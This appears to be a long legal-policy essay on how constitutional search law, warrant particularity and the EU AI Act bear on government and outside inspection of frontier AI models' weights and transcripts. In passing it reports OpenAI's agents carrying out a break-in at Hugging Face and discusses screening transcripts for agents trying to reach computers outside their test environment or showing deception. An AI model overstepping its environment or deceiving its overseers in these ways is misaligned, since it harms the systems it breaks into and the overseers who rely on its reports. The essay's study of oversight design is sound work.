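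The other case concerns New York City rules that require car services to send the city a record of every completed trip, every month, for as long as they operate there. A federal judge upheld the rules in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules*. According to the Cato Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*, which sides with Wheely, the judge considered the industry closely regulated. Wheely has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in a supporting brief that the judge made the exception too broad and misunderstood the purpose of review before compliance. The Chamber's page on the case listed the appeal as pending in the summer.

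These rulings suggest that a government can require permanent access to a regulated business, at least if the access is limited to one well-defined kind of information, such as a boat's position. Access to model weights is much broader, because an inspector who has them can ask the model anything.

### Standing access to model weights

Suppose Congress let a federal agency examine any frontier model's weights at any time to check that the developer was meeting its safety duties. Would the agency need a warrant?

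The Fourth Amendment would limit an inspection only if the government were conducting a search. An agency probably would not be conducting one if it opened an ordinary account and questioned a public model as any customer could. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who browsed and bought magazines in a shop open to the public had not searched it. A model's weights are different because the developer owns them and keeps them secret. In the hotel case, the appeals court had treated guest registers as the hotels' property, which they had a right to keep private, and it is hard to see why weights would get less protection.

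If the agency also wanted transcripts of users' conversations, the users might have claims of their own. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location data from Google. A developer's agreement would not necessarily settle whether its users' conversations were protected.

Then the agency would have to show that frontier AI is closely regulated. It could start with *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the case about mines, in which the Supreme Court said it would be absurd if "new or emerging industries" could never face warrantless inspections simply because their regulation was recent. The Court gave nuclear power as an example. Burger lost even though New York had added its junkyard inspection rule only in 1979.

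The agency could also argue that the danger comes from the product itself. The majority in the hotel case accepted that criminals use hotels, but said that hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous". Most misuse of AI is similar, because a bad customer is using a generally harmless service. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which makes it closer to a mine collapse than to a crime committed by a hotel guest.

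A developer would answer that danger is only part of the test. The Court has also relied on a history of oversight, or at least on regulation so thorough that an owner must expect inspectors. A New York junkyard needed a licence, paid a fee, kept a police book and displayed its registration number on the vehicles and parts it sold. No federal statute requires a developer to get a licence before training a frontier model. The inspection law alone could not easily make AI development closely regulated, since the Court observed that Los Angeles had "wisely" refrained from arguing that its ordinance did this for hotels. And an exception for frontier developers would soon cover ordinary software companies if today's frontier models become cheap enough for them to train.

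The developer has the better argument as long as little other regulation accompanies the inspection power. If Congress passed a full licensing system, with duties to test, keep records and report incidents, the agency would probably win this part of the case. Courts that treat lobster fishing as a closely regulated industry would have trouble explaining why the licensed development of dangerous models is not one.

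The agency would still have to meet the three conditions from the junkyard case. Preventing catastrophic accidents is a substantial interest. Necessity is harder to show. Mine inspectors need surprise because warned operators can hide hazards, but a finished model's weights need not change between a request and a visit. The law could require developers to record a cryptographic hash of each model at release. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. An inspector could recompute the hash months later to confirm that the developer had handed over the same model.

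Surprise inspections would matter more for models in use inside the company, because a developer could stop a risky experiment or delete its logs before a judge had ruled. So the case for skipping the warrant is weaker for weights, the most sensitive material, than for some related records.

The hypothetical law would almost certainly fail on scope. Much like the hotel ordinance, it sets no limit on timing, since "whenever it wished" allows an inspection at any moment. Like Entick's warrant, it gives a clear description but no useful limit. "The weights" describes the material exactly, but inspectors could test whether the model helps with biological weapons one day and what opinions it gives on tax policy the next.

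A better-drafted law could still give inspectors a standing right to inspect. It might specify which models qualify, how often inspectors may visit and which hazards they may test for, and require that the weights stay on the developer's machines. The Court has approved a programme that required at least four mine inspections a year, so repeated visits alone do not violate the Fourth Amendment. Inspectors would not need to justify each visit if the statute had already specified its purpose.

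### Demanding the files instead

An agency may not need to visit a company if it can order the company to hand over records with an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without going to a judge. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted demands for wage and hour records. The Supreme Court held that there had been no actual search, since no officer had entered their offices or taken anything. At most, the Fourth Amendment protected the publishers from demands that were too vague or too broad.

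Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt*, the Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to order salt producers to report on how they were complying with a court decree. The Court said an agency may investigate because it suspects that someone is breaking the law, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is. The demand must be within the agency's legal authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant to the inquiry. The Court added that an inquiry into a company's affairs could be so sweeping and so unrelated to the matter under investigation that it would exceed the agency's power.

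A company that objects can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena before it suffers any penalty. Los Angeles had not offered its hotels this review. The majority in that case thought it would burden the government little, because officers in the field could fill in a simple form, most businesses would comply, and a 2002 count had found about 335 such subpoena powers across the federal government. If an officer suspected that a hotel would alter its register, he could guard it until the hearing. An agency that needed surprise could get a warrant without telling the business in advance.

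The rules on subpoenas suit safety reports and test results well, but they might make it easier for an agency to get a copy of a model's weights than to inspect the model in the developer's building, even though a copy creates a far greater risk of theft. A demand for the weights of one named model, as released on a given date, is about as definite as a demand can be, and it would be relevant if the agency's job included testing models. A judge can refuse a demand that is unduly burdensome, and a developer would certainly argue that this one is. But the Fourth Amendment cases were mostly about paper records such as payroll ledgers, and a copy of a ledger does not let its holder run the business in the way that a copy of the weights lets its holder run the model.

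The developer's property rights also offer some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law made clear that the agency could use and disclose them. An AI statute could therefore reduce this protection by stating in advance that the government may use and disclose what developers submit. The usual remedy is also compensation after the fact, which would do little to repair the harm if a developer's weights leaked.

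### The state as visitor

The best historical argument for standing inspection comes from corporate law. English law gave every corporation a "visitor", someone entitled to look into its affairs and correct abuses. The visitor of a college or hospital was usually the founder or someone the founder had chosen, while the king, acting through the courts, was the visitor of ordinary corporations. American states adopted the idea and claimed a right to check that each corporation kept to its charter and obeyed the law, because the states had created corporations by granting those charters.

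In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), which arose from an antitrust investigation of tobacco companies, the Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation receives special privileges from the state, so the legislature keeps a right to investigate how it has used them. The federal government had a similar right when enforcing its own laws on interstate commerce. Officials exercising this power, called visitors, did not need to suspect wrongdoing. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Court contrasted this sort of supervision of banks with an ordinary lawsuit, in which judges would prevent "undirected rummaging" through a bank's records.

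Visitation would fit some AI companies well. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A visitor checking whether Anthropic was keeping to its charter would be asking about safety, and might reasonably want to inspect the models' internals.

Modern courts probably would not accept visitation, a state's power to inspect the corporations it creates, as a substitute for a warrant. Even in *Hale*, the Court found the demand for documents far too sweeping because it called for nearly all of one company's correspondence and agreements with several others. Barlow's business was also a corporation, and it won. Visitation shows that continuing inspection of companies is much older than AI, and it helps explain why judges give corporations less privacy than individuals, but it probably does not let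 an agency enter a developer's offices unannounced. A developer could also avoid a state's claim to this power by incorporating elsewhere.

### Inspection powers used for something else

A looser standard for inspections tempts officials to use them for other purposes. In 2025 immigration officers asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, for an administrative warrant to search a private business, including any locked rooms. They wanted to find people in the country unlawfully and investigate whether the owner was employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused the request in *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025).

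Edison reasoned that the search was criminal, whatever the government called it, because the owner could face criminal penalties. He noted that the ordinary criminal rules already provided a warrant for finding a person, and he found an inspection warrant unsuitable because "people are not documents or safety hazards". The government had also identified particular employees whose papers did not match their identities, yet it wanted permission to look for anyone its agents might suspect, which Edison considered a general warrant.

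The government relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, a 1981 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed an administrative warrant for an immigration raid. Edison pointed out that employers faced no penalties for hiring unauthorised workers until Congress introduced them in 1986. The law firm blog Inside Privacy reports that in June he refused a second, similar application from the government.

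His argument about criminal penalties goes too far if taken literally. The Supreme Court noted in Camara's case that cities enforce most housing and fire codes through criminal law, but still allowed inspection warrants on the lower standard. If the possibility of a criminal penalty ruled out these warrants, few regulators could use them. The objection to the open-ended search is stronger. Edison supported it with a Fifth Circuit ruling that geofence warrants, which collect data on every phone in an area, are always unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has since avoided the harder questions about those warrants, according to Law360's *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case*, so that support may not last.

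A magistrate judge's decision binds no other court, and other appeals courts have followed the 1981 case, but this decision is still a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI inspection law. The court in the hotel case also assumed that an inspection programme must have a main purpose other than ordinary crime control. An agency with permission to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge should expect legal trouble if it uses the visit to look for evidence in an unrelated prosecution. But if the law describes the agency's purpose as "AI safety" in general, a court may struggle to decide which prosecutions are unrelated.

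### Inspections the Amendment does not reach

A company can consent to a government inspection, and most do. The consent must be voluntary, and it covers what a reasonable person would have understood the company to agree to. If a developer signs a testing agreement with an agency, the terms largely determine what the agency may inspect, much as the description in a warrant does. A developer that agrees to "full cooperation" gives up much of the protection that narrower terms could have provided.

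It may be harder to decide whether the consent is free. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a woman's consent because an officer had told her he had a warrant. Agencies can pressure AI companies without claiming to have one. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction these companies "faces few clear limits". A developer that fears losing contracts or permissions might agree to an inspection it would rather refuse. Courts would probably still uphold its consent, because companies with good lawyers often accept terms they dislike.

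The Fourth Amendment restrains only American governments. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that it does not apply to searches by private people. It also does not cover foreign regulators acting under their own law. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to outside evaluators does not depend on it. METR could read every file at Anthropic by agreement without raising a Fourth Amendment question, unless a government directed the work closely enough to make METR its agent.

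## How have courts applied particularity to digital data?

When officers search a house, the size of the thing they want limits where they may look. An officer looking for a rifle may not open a spice box. *Making Warrants Great Again*, Granick's paper on the ACLU's arguments about digital warrants, uses this example to contrast searches of houses with searches of computers. A spreadsheet of drug sales could be in any folder, and its owner could have renamed it to look like a holiday photograph, so even a warrant that describes the spreadsheet precisely can give an officer a reason to open every file on the drive.

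### Copy first, search later

Officers therefore rarely search a computer where they find it. They take it away or copy the whole drive, then examine the copy in a laboratory. An examination can take weeks, and browsing the original changes timestamps and other potential evidence. Since 2009 the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have expressly let officers seize or copy a storage device under a warrant and review it later. The rules set a deadline for the seizure or copying but not for the review.

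Most courts accept that officers will take far more data than they have grounds to search. Granick mostly accepts this too, since the alternative is police staying in somebody's home while they sort files. But officers don't always need to take everything. In *Commonwealth v. Green*, a Pennsylvania case, officers had a warrant for all the computer equipment in a house. They used a portable tool to identify which devices held uTorrent, the file-sharing program used in the crime, and left the others. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2006 that the government must give the magistrate facts showing why a blanket seizure is justified in the particular case.

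Police may ordinarily search an arrested person's pockets without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), officers in San Diego had extended this to David Riley's smartphone, where they found photographs and videos that helped connect him to a shooting. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they needed a warrant. It rejected the comparison between searching a phone and searching a pocket, noting that a typical phone of the time could hold millions of pages of text.

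The government also suggested in *Riley* that agencies could write protocols for files that a phone displays but a company stores elsewhere. The Court thought this was probably a good idea, but said that the founders "did not fight a revolution to gain the right to government agency protocols". The same objection would apply to an AI regulator that promised to restrain its inspectors through internal guidance.

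The Court told police to get a warrant but said almost nothing about what the warrant should contain. It did much the same in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling 5–4 that police generally need a warrant to get a week of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had used. Lower courts had to work out how a warrant could limit the search of a drive.

### Evidence in plain view

Under the plain view doctrine, an officer who is lawfully searching for one thing may seize another if he comes across it and can tell immediately that it is evidence of a crime. An officer looking for a rifle in a house will come across only some of its contents, but an officer who may open every file on a computer can bring all of them into plain view.

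In *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective was searching a computer for records of drug dealing when he opened a picture file and found child pornography. He then spent hours opening more pictures. The Tenth Circuit let prosecutors rely on the first image but not the rest, because the detective had abandoned the search that the warrant permitted. He would have had a better argument if he had opened the same pictures to check for drug records. The Fourth Circuit made that argument easier in *United States v. Williams* (2010), when it held that a warrant to search a computer implies permission to open every file at least briefly, and that the officer's motive for doing so doesn't matter.

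The most important dispute about plain view on computers arose from steroid testing in baseball. In 2003 Major League Baseball tested its players under an agreement that promised confidentiality, and a company called Comprehensive Drug Testing kept the list of results. Federal agents investigating a steroid supplier learned that ten players had tested positive, and got a warrant for those players' records. The company's staff offered to hand over just those records, but the agents copied a whole directory, which included results for hundreds of other players and many people outside baseball. The warrant required computer specialists to sort the data first, but the lead investigator went through the directory himself. The government used what he found to get more warrants, and argued that the other names had been in plain view.

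The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. It reasoned that if agents must open everything to find what a suspect has hidden, and everything they open counts as being in plain view, they have a strong incentive to take as much as they can. In a 2009 opinion, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski set out rules for future digital warrants. The opinion said that magistrates should insist that the government agree not to rely on the plain view doctrine. It also said that specialists or outsiders should separate the relevant data from the rest, using a protocol designed to find only what the warrant covers, and that the government should return or destroy everything else.

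The Justice Department complained that computer searches had stopped in some districts, in a brief signed by then Solicitor General Elena Kagan. In 2010 the court reissued its decision and moved the rules into a concurring opinion, which is not binding. The government still lost the case, but by then reporters had learned and published several of the players' names, so the ruling could not keep those names secret.

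### Protocols, filters, logs and deletion

Courts and scholars have continued to debate Kozinski's proposals and similar ones. A search protocol sets out in advance how officers will search, for instance by listing folders, date ranges and search terms. Granick argues that forensic tools now make such narrow searches practical. But a magistrate who has never seen the drive can't know which terms will work. Suspects use nicknames and code words, and a scanned document may contain no searchable text.

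Law professors also disagree about whether magistrates may impose protocols. Orin Kerr argued in 2010 that magistrates have no general authority to dictate how officers carry out a warrant. Paul Ohm replied that without such limits, a warrant for a huge hard drive may be too general to issue. Vermont's Supreme Court took a middle position in 2012, in an identity theft case where a judge had attached ten conditions to a warrant for computers. The court upheld nearly all of them but struck out the one that stopped police from relying on the plain view doctrine, because a judge issuing a warrant could not set aside a legal doctrine.

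Another approach is to have a separate team sort the data and pass on only what the warrant covers. This keeps the rest from the investigators, but other officials still see it. The sorters may also miss things, since someone who doesn't know the case can't tell why an odd invoice matters. And investigators may ignore the separation, as they did with the baseball records. Judges have been especially wary of government teams that sort lawyers' confidential files. In 2006, the Sixth Circuit compared one proposed arrangement to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse. An independent reviewer is easier to trust, but usually slower and more expensive.

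Query logging leaves officers freer to search but records what they searched for. Granick favours it because a judge can then check whether the searches stayed within the warrant. But a log only helps if somebody reads it, and the person with the most reason to read it is usually a defendant, so a search that leads to no charges may never be reviewed. Search terms can also be ambiguous. In a drug case, a query for "cash" looks the same in the log whether the officer was looking for drug money or unpaid tax.

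Deletion addresses a later problem, that police may keep the irrelevant data and come back to it. In 2003 Army investigators copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, while investigating some of his clients. They kept the complete copies, and in 2006 the government got a new warrant to search them for evidence that Ganias himself had evaded tax. A Second Circuit panel ruled in 2014 that the government should not have kept files outside the first warrant for so long. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether they had kept the files lawfully.

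The full court explained why deletion is awkward. An exact copy of a drive helps prove that nobody has tampered with the evidence, and removing parts of the copy may make this harder to prove. The defence may also need files that the prosecution thought irrelevant. Granick wants police to delete data once it is no longer relevant or the case is over, but also advises investigators to store an exact copy securely in case anyone questions the data's authenticity. Investigators can do both if the copy has an expiry date, although appeals can keep a case open for many years.

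### Restricting use instead of access

Kerr proposed a different solution in a 2015 article. He accepts that officers will copy everything and may have to look at much of it, but would generally bar them from using anything outside the warrant, so they would gain little by browsing. He argues that copying a whole drive is reasonable only because officers need to do it to find the evidence the warrant describes. If they use the remaining files for something else, that justification no longer applies, and keeping those files becomes an unreasonable seizure.

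Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule under the state constitution in *State v. Mansor* (2018). A father whose baby had been fatally injured told police that he had looked online for advice before calling for help. Police examined his computer and found searches about child abuse from months earlier. The court accepted that examiners may need to look widely through a computer, but held that prosecutors could use only what the warrant had properly authorised police to look for, which was his internet activity on the day he called for help.

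Restricting how police use what they find may force them to disregard serious crimes they discovered honestly. Under a strict version of the rule, an officer who found a video of a murder while looking for false invoices could not use it. It would also be hard to prove that an officer had not followed up a lead from a file he was supposed to ignore. If the main harm is that a stranger has read someone's diary, a restriction on use would not prevent it.

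Granick favours both narrowing searches at the outset and then barring the use of irrelevant data as evidence of other offences. Some courts are moving in this direction. In *State v. Serrano* (2023), which Granick cites, the court held that irrelevant information from a lawful digital search could not even serve as grounds for a second warrant.

### A circle around a credit union

With a geofence warrant, police start from a place and a time, not from a suspect or a device as in all the cases above. They require a company to say which phones were there. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* notes that lawyers often call these "reverse warrants", because police work backwards from the crime scene to a suspect. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Its Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20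 metres.

On May 20, 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but police could not learn anything more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant that followed a three-step procedure Google had developed with law enforcement. The U.S. Supreme Court described the steps in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

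| Step | Phones covered | What Google supplied | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 19 that Google found within 150 metres of the credit union | Locations inside the circle, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. |
| 2 | Nine of the 19 | Locations inside and outside the circle, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. |
| 3 | Three of the nine | Identifying details, including names and phone numbers | Not applicable |

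One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and afterwards moved directly toward a residential area. He pleaded guilty but appealed the trial judge's refusal to exclude the evidence.

The first step had clear limits, though they weren't especially tight. The circle had a radius of 150 metres and covered about 70,000 square metres, including a church. At the second step, police could see where nine people had gone over two hours, inside or outside the circle, and the data showed some of them travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

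The warrant set no real test for choosing those nine. Officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. They first asked for the additional data and account details of all 19, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The warrant was therefore most specific about the least revealing data, and it let the officers decide whose movements and names they would get.

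### What the Supreme Court decided and what it left open

On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed that this was a search but relied on property law, reasoning that the location history belonged to Chatrie much as a paper diary would.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that officers could choose those two hours with hindsight from a database that tracked people's movements continuously, so the short extract did little to limit their power. The same reasoning applies to an inspector who asks for only five agent transcripts but can choose any five from a complete archive.

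The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The majority declined to apply the doctrine because Google had repeatedly urged users to turn the feature on without explaining how much it would record, and because users reasonably regarded the records as their own, like emails or photographs stored on Google's servers.

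The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It left the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant was sufficiently particular and supported by probable cause at each of the three steps. It also declined to consider whether the officers' good-faith reliance on the warrant would allow prosecutors to use the evidence even if the search was unlawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unconstitutional. She objected that the officers had obtained increasingly sensitive information without returning to a magistrate to justify it.

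Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in different parts by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He called the decision an advisory opinion, because it would almost certainly not help Chatrie, and said the procedure was obsolete. Google moved location histories onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants. On the main question, Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location and had taken the risk that Google would pass it on. He also asked why two hours of movements around a credit union should get more protection than bank records, which can reveal a person's politics, religion and medical treatment. The majority has no very satisfying answer, because it left the older decision on bank records standing.

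In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about a mail robbery in Mississippi, the Fifth Circuit had gone much further than the Supreme Court. It held that geofence warrants are "categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", as EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026) recounts. To find the few phones inside a geofence, Google had to search the records of hundreds of millions of users, and police had no particular reason to suspect any of them. If that alone makes a warrant general, reducing the area or period covered cannot make it valid. But this reasoning may rule out too many searches, since computers often check large numbers of records that no person ever sees. The trial judge in Chatrie's case objected more narrowly that police lacked probable cause for each person inside the geofence.

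Other courts have disagreed about how far such objections go. EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* lists a 2025 ruling in Texas that upheld a narrow geofence warrant in a murder case. It also lists a February 2025 ruling that refused warrants for "tower dumps", which are records of all phones that connected to a cell tower.

After *Chatrie*, nobody knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit had scheduled argument in the case by October 20 (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026) but does not appear to have ruled yet. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). The court could still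 avoid the question by relying on the officers' good faith.

### Limits that do not depend on a place

None of these cases concerns the inspection of an AI model, so any lesson for AI oversight is an extrapolation. The most useful lesson is that an authorisation can limit a search of a huge body of material without dividing it into separate areas. It can specify which query an inspector may run, at which stages they receive more information, and what they may do with the results.

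A warrant served on OpenAI in 2025 shows how narrow a query can be. Pfefferkorn explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the administrator of several child abuse sites told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government asked OpenAI to find the account behind those exact exchanges. That query was very unlikely to identify the wrong person, whereas a request for everyone who had looked up a street address could cover both an arsonist and a pizza delivery driver. But the government also wanted details of the user's other conversations, so the precise query did much more to limit whose data it got than how much data it got about that person.

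An AI inspector's query could work similarly. Instead of all the transcripts from a month of testing, an authorisation might cover those in which an agent tried to connect to a computer outside the test environment. It would share the weakness of search protocols, because an agent might have caused trouble in a way that nobody thought to search for. The inspector would need some way to ask for a wider query. (Activations are a harder case, since a developer may have no stored record of them to search.)

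Stages can provide that, if someone other than the inspector decides when to move on. An inspector might start with counts and short extracts, then have to explain what they showed before getting complete transcripts. In Chatrie's case, no magistrate reviewed the move from one step to the next, and only Google resisted. Google had no stake in the robbery, but OpenAI, which rules on Transluce's requests, has a stake in what Transluce finds. A neutral person would have to decide quickly, because that pilot lasts only six weeks.

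Restrictions on later use matter most when an inspector can't avoid seeing irrelevant material. Someone reading transcripts for signs of deception will also see source code and product plans. A rule could let the inspector read this material but forbid passing it to a competitor or using it in an unrelated investigation. Kerr's critics would ask what happens if the inspector finds evidence of a different and more serious danger. A sensible authorisation would list the dangers outside its purpose that the inspector may still report, and specify who should receive the report.

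## Who may inspect frontier models now, and on what terms?

The European Union has the clearest legal power to inspect a frontier model, but a company's promise provides the broadest access that any outsider is publicly known to have. In the United States, no federal statute entitles an official to examine a model's internals, and the government relies on a voluntary arrangement whose terms it has not published. The easiest way to compare these regimes is to ask who sets the scope, what the inspector may see, for what purpose, for how long, and what anyone may do with the findings.

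### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and state the fines for a misleading answer. An American agency's subpoena has to meet similar standards of relevance and definiteness. Neither the request nor the subpoena requires suspicion of wrongdoing.

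Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, or the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. The grounds for an evaluation are that the information obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or that the AI Office wants to investigate "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access through an API (an interface that lets outside software query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

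The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline for providing access. It must also mention the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the official must set all this out before seeing anything, the request is quite close to a scoped authorisation. Halifax's warrants against the *North Briton* would not have met the first requirement, because they had no legal basis.

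Article 92 leaves some parts of scope unspecified, though. It does not require the Commission to list the tests it will run. The deadline covers when the developer must open the model to inspection, but the article requires no end date for access. It doesn't mention weights either, and "source code" does not obviously include them, because people write source code whereas weights come out of training. The phrase about further technical means is probably broad enough to cover weights, but a developer asked for a full copy would contest that reading.

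No neutral person approves the request either. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but does not need its consent. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. If that is the first time a judge reviews the dispute, the developer is in much the same position as the Los Angeles hotel owners, who had to refuse an inspection and risk a penalty before anyone would review the demand. The Act does allow the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access, which will presumably settle most disagreements.

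The rules on handling data after an inspection are stricter than any American courts have settled for copied hard drives. Under Article 78, the authorities must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market.

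Article 74(13), the Act's narrowest access rule, lets national authorities see source code only on a reasoned request, only if they need it to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the developer's data and documents have proved insufficient. American wiretap law similarly requires investigators to explain why ordinary methods have failed or would not work. But Article 74(13) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a frontier model does not count as one merely because it is powerful. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying the requirements that authorities would use this access to check.

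The Act may not cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. Its duties generally apply once a developer places a model on the market, and its introductory text suggests that internal use usually doesn't count as doing so. An unreleased model that writes code for its own developer could therefore fall outside Article 92, although the company programmes described below focus mainly on such models.

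A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail about outside evaluators and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders test their models for systemic risks before release, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

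The code lets developers decide how much access is adequate for a given test and which applicants are qualified, but it gives them less discretion over publication. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy, and that policy can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### An unpublished framework in Washington

The American government has tested frontier models by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for a wider "voluntary framework", under which the government could access the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

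The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, regards the result as a licensing system in practice. After seeing Anthropic lose its best products for nearly three weeks, other developers will hesitate to refuse voluntary inspection.

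The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details in early November.

Only the 30-day period of this regime is public. The framework may contain sensible limits on what testers can examine and what they can do with the results. Companies that have read it might know those limits, but because the document is secret, nobody else can check whether testers stay within them.

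### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure by developers rather than inspection. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from models used internally, every three months by default.

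The developer writes all of these documents. It may redact the published ones to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and could presumably demand records in an investigation, but the statute contains no express right to test a model or examine its weights.

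New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's audit requirement goes further than either because the auditor works for neither the state nor the developer's own safety team. But the developer hires the auditor, and the audit checks compliance with the statute, so its depth depends heavily on what the statute requires.

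A federal bill from 2025 would have gone furthest. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include a system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

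The bill describes the material clearly and leaves almost nothing out. The only real limit is that the department must need the material for the programme. The programme is meant to measure how likely these systems are to cause serious incidents, such as loss of control or attacks on critical infrastructure, and that purpose could justify nearly any test. The bill is more explicit about weights than Article 92 and requires less of the official who wants them, since the developer wouldn't be entitled to reasons for each request. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it.

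Congress hasn't enacted the bill or a later one, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which dates from July 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two promises in September

The company programmes began with two different promises, and much of the later argument comes from confusing them. Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, Altman on September 12. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

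The other promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A partnership implies no particular depth of access, so a company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm to review a single report.

OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge when it said so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had meanwhile published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify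 for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, because attackers can't exploit that finding directly.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

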